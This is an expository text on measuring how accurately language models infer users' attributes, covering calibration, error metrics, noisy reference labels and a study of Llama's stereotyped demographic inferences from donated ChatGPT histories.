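Overall calibration can also hide opposite errors in different groups, which is why *The Confidence Trap* (2026) proposes measuring it separately by gender. Suppose a model is always 80% confident, and is right about 90% of men and 70% of women. If it is tested on equal numbers of men and women, it looks perfectly calibrated overall, although it is overconfident about women and underconfident about men.

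Recent models can be badly calibrated when they guess who wrote a text. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Random matching would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a confidence of only 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence (64%) was close to its accuracy (63%), but the two can match overall even if a model is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to being correct or higher for wrong answers.

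These accuracy figures don't apply to users in general, because Lee used only three texts and they run against stereotype, with the 17-year-old writing the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual. But the weak link between confidence and correctness also appears in tasks other than guessing ages. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference between the confidence models gave to their right and wrong answers on multiple-choice questions.

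Some "confidence" scores rate the strength of the evidence for an inference rather than the probability that it is correct. In the prompt that *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* used to extract user attributes from conversations, confidence is 0.9 to 1.0 when the user stated something explicitly or made it very clear, and 0.3 to 0.59 when they only weakly implied it. Computing a Brier score from these numbers would treat 0.5 as a 50% probability of being correct, although the prompt doesn't define it that way.

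### Mean error and correlation

For an attribute measured in numbers, such as age in years, researchers can score how far off the model was. Offering a few categories makes the task easier. Claude Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old's answer to the right writer in 33 of 36 attempts, but when Lee asked for an age without offering options, only 26% of its estimates were within three years of 17 or gave a range that included it.

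The most common score for numerical predictions is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between prediction and reference. A model can get a low error by predicting the average for everyone. Suppose four users rate themselves from 1 to 7 on how reliable and how outgoing they are. One model gives everyone the group average. Another reproduces every difference between the users but rates them all one point too low.

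| User | Reliable: self-rating | Average for everyone | One point too low | Outgoing: self-rating | Average for everyone | One point too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Chloe | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The averaging model can't tell the four people apart, but its mean error is 0.5 points, half the other model's 1.0.

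The *correlation* between predictions and self-ratings gives the opposite result, if the researcher calculates it separately for each trait. It measures whether users with higher self-ratings also get higher predictions, not how far off the predictions are. The model that rates everyone too low has a perfect correlation of 1 on both traits. The psychologist David Kenny calls this kind of error *constant bias*, the difference between the average perception and the average truth. The averaging model's predictions don't vary between users, so its correlation is undefined, and researchers usually count it as zero.

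This test doesn't work if a researcher pools the traits. The averaging model's correlation across all eight ratings is 0.90 because its predictions reflect that these people consider themselves more reliable than outgoing. The same problem arises if a researcher calculates a correlation across many questions for each person.

Real studies show the same pattern. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model people's answers to over 500 survey questions and had it answer new questions as each person would. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the mean absolute error divided by the range of the answer scale. The model's accuracy was 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 it scored with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation across people between the model's answers and their actual answers, calculated for each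 question and then averaged, was only 0.197.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed predictions for most of these questions and three other datasets. In all four, giving each person the average of other people's answers was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. That baseline had an advantage, since it used other people's answers to the same question and the language model had none. To remove the benefit of knowing the average, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions. They then squared the correlation between what remained:

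de-meaned R² = correlation(answer − average answer, prediction − average answer)²

The scores ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. A low score can also come from people answering inconsistently, which needs a separate correction. The little the model captured was specific to the person. When the researchers swapped predictions between participants in the data from Peng and colleagues, the score fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%.

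### Knowing people and knowing this person

Psychologists met this problem decades ago when they studied how well people judge each other. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a report that he developed into a well-known article in 1955, showed that a single accuracy score mixes four kinds of error. The formulas use squared errors. Write y for a prediction and x for the person's own rating, with a bar for an average:

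- *Elevation* is the error in the overall level: (ȳ − x̄)².
- *Differential elevation* is the error in who rates themselves higher or lower across all traits. It is the average over users of [(ȳ_user − ȳ) − (x̄_user − x̄)]².
- *Stereotype accuracy* is the error in which traits people in general rate higher. It is the average over traits of [(ȳ_trait − ȳ) − (x̄_trait − x̄)]².
- *Differential accuracy* is the error in each person's particular pattern of traits. It is the average of (y′ − x′)², where x′ = x − x̄_user − x̄_trait + x̄, and y′ is the same for predictions.

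The four add up to the mean squared error. Despite the names, a lower number is better in every row. For the two models above:

| Component | Average for everyone | One point too low |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 1 |
| Differential elevation | 0.125 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.375 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1 |

All of the averaging model's error is in the two components that concern differences between people. The other model's error is entirely in the overall level, so a researcher could correct it by adding one point to every prediction.

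Cronbach also worked out how much a judge's predictions should vary between people. The error is smallest when the spread of the predictions equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between predictions and truth. For example, if pupils' IQs have a standard deviation of 16, and a teacher's estimates have the right average and correlate 0.40 with the real scores, the best spread for the estimates is 0.40 × 16 = 6.4 points. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then 14.7. If the estimates vary as much as the real scores do, the error is 17.5, which is worse than the 16 from giving every pupil the average. So a model with only weak evidence about its users will make smaller errors if it treats them as nearly alike. A low error may come from predictions that barely differ between users, and a high one may come from a model that can tell users apart but exaggerates the differences.

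Later researchers reduced the four components to two. *Normative accuracy* is knowing what people in general are like, and *distinctive accuracy* is knowing how this person differs from them. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, measured both in 547 students who met one another in pairs for two to three minutes and then rated each other's personalities. They fitted a single equation to the ratings of all the traits together, using the average self-rating for each trait:

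rating = b₀ + b₁ × average self-rating + b₂ × (this person's self-rating − average self-rating) + error

With the ratings centred, b₁ measures how closely strangers' impressions follow the typical student, and b₂ measures how closely they follow the particular student being rated. The impressions were mostly of a typical student, since b₁ was 0.82 and b₂ was 0.09. When a student's self-rating was one point further above the average, strangers' ratings rose by only about 0.09 points.

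High normative accuracy doesn't prove that a judge knows much about people, because most people describe themselves favourably. Tissera and colleagues point out that someone who simply thinks well of everybody will match the average profile. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* describes a theory predicting that people who try harder to be accurate will gain distinctive accuracy and lose normative accuracy. If so, a score that combined the two could stay the same while the judge learned more about the person.

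A user model that assumes an average user can likewise be right about many attributes of many people. To show that a model has learned about one person, a study has to measure what the conversation adds to that baseline. One of the researchers behind *Language Models Model Us* later suggested measuring how much better a model predicts a user's writing after it has seen more of that user's other writing, which doesn't require choosing any attributes.

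## Allowing for errors in the reference

All these scores measure agreement with the reference, even where the reference is wrong. If a user ticks the wrong box in a survey, a model that is right about them loses a point, and a model that makes the same mistake gains one. How much this distorts a score depends on whether the model and the reference tend to be wrong about the same people.

### When the errors are unrelated

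Suppose a model correctly judges whether users have children 90% of the time, and researchers check it against survey labels that are wrong 5% of the time. For a yes-or-no attribute, the model and the label agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated,

observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Here a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of labels that are wrong. With a = 0.90 and e = 0.05, the model appears to be right 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86). With the same labels, even a perfect model would appear to be right only 95% of the time.

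A researcher who knows e from another source can reverse the calculation:

a = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.90

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) mentions an early medical example. Computer diagnosis seems to make more errors than it really does if researchers assume the physician they compare it with is always right.

The distortion is larger for rare attributes. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that finds 80% of the people who have an attribute and clears 80% of those who don't. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have the attribute, and the reference is wrong about 10% of each group. The reference then marks 180 people as having the attribute, 90 of them wrongly. The classifier flags 72 of the 90 who have it and 18 of the 90 who don't, so its recall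 appears to be 50% (90 of 180) instead of 80%. Its specificity hardly changes, at 79%.

### When the model and the reference share mistakes

If the errors are related, agreement depends on how often the model and the reference are wrong about the same person. With s for the share of users about whom both are wrong,

observed agreement = a − e + 2s

The table applies this to the model that is right 90% of the time and the labels that are wrong 5% of the time.

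| Share of the labels' errors that the model repeats | Observed agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 90% |
| 10% (unrelated errors) | 86% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| All | 95% | 90% |

Agreement overstates accuracy when the model repeats more than half of the reference's errors. In an extreme case that Foody simulated, the reference was wrong 30% of the time, and the classifier was no better than a coin toss and repeated all of the reference's errors. If half the people have the attribute, this classifier agrees with the reference 80% of the time.

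Two methods can make the same mistakes without one copying the other, because some people are harder to classify by any method. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a numerical example with a reference test that detects only half of infected patients but never flags a healthy one. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, a new test that detects 80% of infected patients also appears to detect 80% when measured against this reference. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

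The same could happen if researchers checked a model's inferences about depression against medical records. People with severe depression are probably more likely to have a diagnosis, and their depression may also be easier to recognise from their messages. The model's recall among diagnosed users would then overstate its recall among all depressed users.

Shared errors are more dangerous than unrelated ones because they make a model look better than it is. A researcher who ignores unrelated errors will underrate the model, but can correct the result if e is known. Correcting for shared errors also requires s, and finding s requires a second, more accurate measurement of the same people. If the researcher applies the correction for unrelated errors when the errors are shared, it raises the score further. The model in the bottom row of the table is wrong about one user in ten, but this correction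 gives it a perfect score of (0.95 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 1.

Shared errors can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model is right only 86% of the time but repeats all of the labels' errors. It agrees with the labels 91% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the labels' errors, agrees with them only 86% of the time, so the less accurate model appears better.

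Collecting more data doesn't correct mistakes that the model and the reference share, because the same mistakes recur with the new participants. A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance in who takes part. With 10,000 users, the 95% in the table would still be wrong, even though its margin of sampling error would be only about 0.4 percentage points.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliable measures

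For attributes measured on a scale, such as extraversion, random errors in either measure weaken the correlation between the two measures. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, call this effect *attenuation* and complain that biologists have largely neglected it.

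Write a user's questionnaire score as x = X + error and the model's rating as y = Y + error, where X and Y are the parts that would stay the same if we repeated the measurement. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the square root of the product of their variances. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to X and Y, they leave the covariance unchanged on average but add to both variances:

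Cov(x, y) = Cov(X, Y)

Var(x) = Var(X) + Var(error in x)

and likewise for y. The reliability of x is the share of its variance that is not error, Var(X) / Var(x). Substituting this into the formula for the correlation gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Spearman's *correction for attenuation* rearranges this:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

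In an interview study, a model's personality ratings had an observed correlation of 0.27 with questionnaire scores. If we assume a reliability of 0.75 for the questionnaire and 0.90 for the model's ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.27 / √(0.75 × 0.90) = 0.27 / 0.82 = 0.33.

Whether to correct for error in both measures depends on the question. An assistant usually acts on a single reading of its user, so variation in its ratings from one attempt to the next should count against it. Correcting only for error in the questionnaire gives 0.27 / √0.75 = 0.31.

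The correction shouldn't be used when the two measures share errors. Suppose someone in a good mood gives more outgoing answers to the questionnaire and also chats more cheerfully with the assistant. Their mood raises both scores, so the covariance is no longer free of error. If mood produced the whole correlation of 0.27, the true correlation would be zero, and the correction would move the estimate further from zero.

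The result also depends heavily on the reliabilities. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.50 instead of 0.75, the corrected correlation would be 0.40. Studies estimate reliability from samples, so the correction is unstable when the measures are poor. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated tests of how well people suppress automatic responses, with a true correlation of 0.80 between the tests. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

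A corrected correlation describes what better measurements might show. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker relays warnings that it isn't directly comparable with an uncorrected one, is unsuitable for significance tests, and doesn't improve the measures themselves. An assistant that relies on these personality ratings is still using ratings that correlate 0.27 with the questionnaire.

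Where possible, it is better to reduce the error by measuring each person more than once. Averaging two questionnaires that each have a reliability of 0.75 raises the reliability to 0.86 and the expected correlation with the model's ratings from 0.27 to 0.29. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce attenuation, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* also notes.

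The correction accounts only for random error. If people consistently describe themselves as more outgoing than they are, the corrected figure still measures how well the model matches their exaggerated self-descriptions.

### Dividing by the person's agreement with themselves

People who answer the same survey question twice, a few weeks apart, often give different answers. It seems unfair to expect a model to match them better than they match themselves. Studies that test models on unseen survey answers therefore often ask each person twice and calculate

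normalised score = model's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves

If a model matches 68% of people's answers and people repeat 80% of their own when asked again, the model's score is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The 80% is the *retest ceiling*.

A model can get a high score because people are inconsistent. Suppose people repeat their answer to a yes-or-no question only 62% of the time. A coin toss matches their answers 50% of the time and scores 0.50 / 0.62 = 0.81, almost as much as the model above. To prevent this, researchers can subtract the agreement expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator. If chance agreement is 50%, the coin toss then scores zero, and the model above scores (0.68 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.60.

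Retesting also can't detect false answers that people give every time. Someone who drinks ten glasses of wine a week but always reports two will look perfectly consistent. Scoring a model against those reports counts two as correct and ten as wrong. This is reasonable for testing whether the model can predict survey answers, but misleading for testing whether it is right about the person.

A model can score above the retest ceiling. Suppose a person has a settled opinion on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer by mistake 10% of the time. Their two answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that always predicts their settled opinion matches 90% of their answers, so its normalised score is 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10. The model scores higher than the person's own retest because it doesn't make their random mistakes.

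By Spearman's formula, even a perfect prediction should correlate with people's answers no higher than the square root of the retest correlation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, uses a human retest correlation of 0.78, pooled from published studies. The maximum is then √0.78 ≈ 0.88, so a model whose predictions correlate 0.50 with people's answers reaches 57% of it. Dividing by 0.78 instead gives 64%, but this compares the model with people's own second answers rather than with a perfect prediction.

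### Telling error from change

People may also answer differently the second time because they have changed. Suppose users say whether they feel stressed during a conversation. They give the same answer 90% of the time when asked again ten minutes later, but only 60% of the time a week later. A model that judges their stress from the conversation matches their first answer 54% of the time. Dividing this by the one-week figure gives 0.90, which is too high because it adjusts for changes in stress that happened after the conversation. Dividing by the ten-minute figure gives 0.60, although people may seem more consistent than they are because they remember their first answer and repeat it.

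A longer interval is appropriate if the model has to predict from old information. For example, if the model has seen only last week's conversation, a fair comparison is how well the user's answer from last week predicts today's answer.

Asking the same people at least three times makes it possible to estimate error and change separately. Random error weakens the correlation between any two rounds by the same amount, whereas gradual change weakens it more as the gap gets longer. Suppose scores correlate 0.72 between January and February, 0.72 between February and March, and 0.648 between January and March. Then

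reliability = (0.72 × 0.72) / 0.648 = 0.80

Dividing 0.72 by this reliability gives 0.90, the correlation between people's true levels in one month and the next. If people hadn't changed, all three correlations would have been 0.80. This method, the *quasi-simplex model*, assumes that the measure is equally reliable in every round, that errors in different rounds are unrelated, and that a person's next level depends on their current level and not on earlier ones.

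For facts such as country of residence, it is simpler to record when they changed. Without those dates, researchers can't distinguish a model that was right at the time of the conversation from one that still gives Brazilian prices to a user who has mentioned moving to Portugal.

### Combining measures when none is trusted

Researchers may have several imperfect measures of an attribute, such as a self-report, a friend's report and the model's read-out, with no reason to treat any of them as the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each source's error rates in this situation. Its example is a patient record, where observers can make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true answer.

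The method can start from a provisional answer for each person, such as the majority view. It calculates how often each source differs from these answers, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the sources that seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. Methods like this are forms of *latent-class analysis* because they sort people into categories that nobody has observed directly.

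This works only if the sources' errors are independent for any given true answer. Among people who have children, for example, the model must be no more likely to be wrong when the friend is wrong. Any agreement beyond chance must then arise because both sources' answers depend on the truth, and we can use the amount of agreement to work out how accurate each source is.

With three measures of a yes-or-no attribute, we can do the calculation by hand if each measure is better than guessing and is equally likely to be wrong about people with and without the attribute. For measures 1 and 2, let k₁₂ be twice their agreement minus 1. Independence implies that

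k₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

and the same holds for the other pairs. Combining the three equations gives the accuracy of measure 3:

2a₃ − 1 = √(k₁₃ × k₂₃ / k₁₂)

Suppose the self-report and the friend agree on 81.5% of users, the self-report and the model on 77%, and the friend and the model on 71%. The values of k are then 0.63, 0.54 and 0.42. For the model, 2a₃ − 1 = √(0.54 × 0.42 / 0.63) = 0.60, so its accuracy a₃ is 80%.

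Now suppose the friend and the model rely on the same stereotypes. Their true accuracy is unchanged, but they share more mistakes and so agree on 80% of users instead of 71%. The same formula now gives wrong answers for all three measures.

| Measure | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when friend and model share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 95% | 95% | 88% |
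| Friend | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| Model | 80% | 80% | 86% |

The friend's report and the model's appear more accurate because they agree with each other, and the self-report appears less accurate than the friend's even though it is the most accurate of the three.

Hui and Walter's method needs only two measures, both applied to two populations in which the attribute is not equally common. Each population provides three independent figures, making six in all. The six unknowns are the two error rates of each measure and the true share of people with the attribute in each population. The method assumes that each measure has the same error rates in both populations and, again, that the errors of the two measures are independent.

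Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests had missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The two skin tests were much more alike, so the close match was not guaranteed.

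For user models, the assumption of equal error rates may be just as hard to meet. A researcher could compare a parenting forum with a gardening forum, where fewer users have young children. But parents on the parenting forum probably mention their children more often, which would make them easier for a model to identify.

A survey of University of Maryland graduates shows how wrong latent-class estimates can be. For *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) asked graduates about poor grades in three ways and checked the answers against university records. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) reports the results for 954 of the graduates. The table shows how often graduates with a D or F on record failed to report it.

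| Question | According to the records | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F? | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| Worst grade received? | 25.0% | 1.2% |

People who concealed a bad grade in one answer probably concealed it in the others too. The analysis could not distinguish them from people with good grades, so it counted most of their false answers as true. But it correctly identified the second question, which the researchers had deliberately made vague, as the worst of the three.

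Spencer explains why such estimates tend to be too favourable. Latent-class analysis fits its hidden categories to the pattern of answers, and these categories can differ from the true ones. If each measure is at least somewhat informative and its error rates are the same for everyone in a hidden category, the error rates calculated from those categories can't be higher than the true rates. Spencer also cites a study in which three hearing tests wrongly flagged 36% to 54% of people with normal hearing, but latent-class analysis estimated these rates at only 13% to 31%.

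Adding more language models as judges is unlikely to provide independent measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on one set of four-choice questions, two models that both answered wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

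Knowing each judge's error rates isn't enough to solve this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three judges, two of which have similar training data and instructions and tend to make the same mistakes. Even with the correct error rates, a method that assumes independence chooses the opposite of the label the evidence supports, because it counts the two similar judges as separate evidence.

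If we make no assumption about how the errors are related, the models' answers alone reveal nothing about how common an attribute is. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that any share from 0% to 100% is then compatible with the answers, however many models or prompts researchers use. Outside evidence about the models' accuracy narrows the range. If a model flags a share w of users, and a check against a trusted reference shows that its sensitivity is at least A and its specificity at least B, the true share lies between

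(w + B − 1) / B and w / A

as long as these values fall between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a model flags 30% of users as parents. If researchers check a representative sample of users against official records and find that sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%, between 22% and 33% of all users are parents. These limits hold no matter how the model's errors are related to those of other models.

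## Age, gender and country compared with reports and documents

Age, gender and country of residence are among the easiest attributes to check, because people know their own and official documents record them. But users seldom state them to a chatbot. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a language model sort 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT by the kind of personal information they contained. About a third contained personal information, but the model put only about 6,300 under age and 1,200 under gender. An assistant that adapts its answers to a user's age or gender must therefore often infer them.

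### Inferences from complete ChatGPT histories

The messages came from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who do paid tasks on the online platform Clickworker. In February 2026 they donated their complete ChatGPT histories and answered a survey. Zaman and Garimella left out the shortest histories, which left 1,057 users. Each user's age and country came from the survey, and their gender came from Clickworker's records, which had only male and female as options. The donors were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries.

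The researchers wanted to know what a model can infer when users don't describe themselves, so they first used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to flag and remove every message in which users gave their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. This would remove a message that began "As a single mother" but keep a question about paying back a loan. The same model then read each user's remaining messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and wrote two or three sentences of reasoning followed by an answer. It chose from four age brackets and two genders, and could name any country.

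This measures what Llama can infer when prompted as an expert demographic predictor, not how ChatGPT represented these people during the conversations.

| Attribute | Share of users with the most common value | Llama's accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed | Llama's weighted F1 | Weighted F1 of a word-and-style classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% | 67% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
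| Gender | 66% | 76% | 30% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Age bracket | 40% | 52% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Weighted F1 averages the groups' F1 scores in proportion to their size, so it can hide poor results for small groups. If every age bracket counts equally, the F1 for age falls from 0.51 to 0.38. The weighted F1 for country, 0.86, also makes the results look better than the accuracy of 81% does. Llama gave 134 answers that were invalid or named a country outside the four, such as the United States. Each of these mistakes lowers recall for the user's real country without lowering precision for any of the four, whereas calling a Pakistani user Indian would also lower precision for India.

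The last column gives the results of a classifier that the researchers trained on word frequencies, writing style and topics. It had an advantage because it was trained on other donors with known attributes, while Llama was not. Even so, Llama's small lead on age is weak evidence that it used more than surface features. On country, the classifier's 0.52 is surprisingly low for a method that counts words, since Portuguese alone should identify most Brazilians. A better baseline would probably narrow the gap with Llama.

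Some of the country score may also come from clues that the filter missed. Its instructions don't mention place of residence, although many of the messages it flagged concerned location. Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied the same donors in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They describe an automatic step that replaced names and places in the files, but they still found the name of a hospital, clinic or doctor, which can indicate the user's country, in 8.6% of the conversations that disclosed health information.

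Llama's predictions did not always improve as it read more. It made its first prediction from the earliest 5% of each user's messages and a new one after each further 5%. Between the first prediction and the last, accuracy rose from 59% to 81% for country, from 43% to 52% for age, and only from 73% to 76% for gender. Zaman and Garimella report that Llama settled on the right country or gender after a median of 5% of a history, but this median excludes the users it never got right. For Brazilians, accuracy fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it. The researchers argue that Portuguese is a strong sign that a user is from Brazil, but that doesn't explain the fall.

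### Whom the model misread

Llama correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men and gave no valid answer for most of the other women it missed. It misclassified 56 of the 697 men as women. Altogether it classified 788 people as men, 91 more than there were. Reading more of each history helped little, as Llama had already identified 46% of the women after a quarter of it.

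The instructions may have contributed. They contained a sample answer for each attribute, including "Male" for gender and 18–24 for age. Running the test again with different ones would show how much the samples mattered.

Llama placed 69% of users aged 18 to 24 in the right age bracket, 51% of those aged 25 to 34, 35% of those aged 35 to 44, and none of the 59 aged 45 or over. Zaman and Hoque's breakdown of the same sample shows that 50 of those 59 were under 55, but confusion near the boundary does not fully explain the errors. Llama's precision and recall for the younger brackets imply that it answered "45+" for at most about 30 of the 1,057 users.

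Llama correctly identified the country of 95% of Indians, 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. Of its 200 errors, 113 placed people in the United States or the United Kingdom. About 60 more placed people from other countries in India, and these may include Pakistanis. Zaman and Garimella write in one passage that the model classified roughly a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis as American or British. That would be about 140 people, but the model gave only 113 such answers in total.

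The answer "United States" was always wrong in this sample because nobody in it lived there. The same guess would be right more often among all ChatGPT users, but it would still be wrong for a fluent English speaker in Lagos or Karachi.

### The stereotypes in the model's reasons

To find out why Llama made these errors, the researchers read 600 of its written reasons, 200 for each attribute, and looked for recurring themes. A second researcher checked 60 of these reasons and agreed with the themes in 92% of cases.

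Four stereotypes stood out. Llama associated questions about Linux, programming or finance with men. It associated advanced technical skill with living in the West, so it placed Nigerian and Pakistani software professionals in the United States or Britain. It labelled users as American when they wrote fluent English without local slang or mention of a local currency. It also associated current interests with youth, and placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in a younger age bracket.

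The errors fit these reasons, but a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer. A stronger test would be to remove the technical messages from the histories of women whom Llama misidentified as men and check whether its answers change.

A stereotype can also be right more often than not and still be wrong about some people. Of the users whom Llama called men, 79% were men. Zaman and Garimella describe two resulting harms. A male programmer loses some privacy because a model can infer his gender from messages that never mention it, while the model is more likely to have the wrong idea of a female programmer.

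Newer models may do better, since Llama 3.3 is old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models were more accurate in a preliminary comparison on 100 predictions per attribute. An 8-billion-parameter Llama was right about gender 62% of the time and age 38%, compared with 76% and 51% for the 70-billion-parameter model the researchers chose. They note that commercial models might be more capable but might also refuse to make such guesses.

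### Comparison with search and video histories

For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers repeated the test with three other records of their behaviour. These donors had also answered questions about their religion, education, income and vote in India's 2024 general election. The table gives the weighted F1 for each record.

| Record | Gender | Age bracket | Education | Religion | Vote | Monthly income |
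|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Google searches | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| YouTube searches | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The scores for gender are high partly because 174 of the 212 donors were men, so calling everyone a man would score 0.74. The scores also differ little between types of record. Llama recognised 20 of the 38 women from their ChatGPT histories, 23 from their Google searches, 22 from their YouTube searches and 18 from the videos they had watched. It made similar mistakes with searches and chats. From searches, it classified women who looked up motorcycles, whiskey or technical certificates as men, and men who looked up romantic Bollywood songs or crafts as women.

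YouTube searches revealed religion best, because people searched for prayers and rituals by name. This comparison may understate how well chats reveal religion, since Zaman and Garimella describe removing statements about religion only from ChatGPT messages. Income was harder to infer because what people search for may have little to do with what they earn. Well-off people mostly searched for ordinary things, while students looked up expensive goods.

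Llama didn't place any of the 18 donors aged 45 or over in the correct age group, whichever of the four records it used. Its difficulty with older users therefore isn't specific to the way they write to ChatGPT. The sample answer "18–24" can't fully explain the difficulty either, because the instructions for Google searches contained no sample answer for age.

The survey also asked these donors about their caste, but the researchers left caste out of the inference tests. They feared that predicting it with a foreign-trained model could make automated caste profiling seem legitimate and reinforce old hierarchies. They did test religion and voting preference, which are also sensitive, so they excluded caste because of the particular dangers they saw in it. They plan a separate study with more safeguards.

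### Health inferences without a health record

Zaman and Hoque used the same 1,057 people's histories to study what users disclose about their health. Llama labelled 21% of their 179,057 conversations as containing personal health information. The survey the donors answered covered only age, gender and country, so the researchers could not check these labels against it. Instead, two of them reviewed 200 of the labels, along with Llama's reasons for them, and judged 94% of the labels correct.

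The reference was therefore the researchers' reading of the conversations. They had no medical records and no reports from the users, and they saw Llama's answers before making their own judgements. The labelling rules also required Llama to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said that the question was about someone else. If a nurse asks about a drug's side effects, Llama may record the nurse as a patient, and a reviewer who follows the same rules will agree.

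The study also examined 7,051 notes about 766 of these users that ChatGPT had saved in its memory for later conversations. Such notes are a user model written in plain language. For about 95% of them, the researchers' software found no request to remember anything in the preceding messages. Some presented a passing complaint as a lasting trait, for example by recording a persistent cough. The researchers could have asked the users whether the notes were true, and whether they were still true months later, but didn't.

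Llama's labels for the notes also contradict each other. It put 2,899 notes in a category of health information but gave at least 1,608 of them the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserve for texts without personal health data. The finding that 41% of the notes concerned health is therefore doubtful. The study would be difficult to repeat because OpenAI has since replaced individual notes with a summary by default, and the data that users can export no longer seems to include the notes.

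### How ChatGPT predicts age

In January 2026, ChatGPT began predicting users' ages and moving suspected minors into a restricted version. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system bases its predictions on topics, times of use, usage patterns over time, how long the account has existed and the user's stated age. If it cannot estimate someone's age with confidence, it applies the restrictions for minors.

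The restricted version has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it also applies to everyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, whatever age the system predicts.

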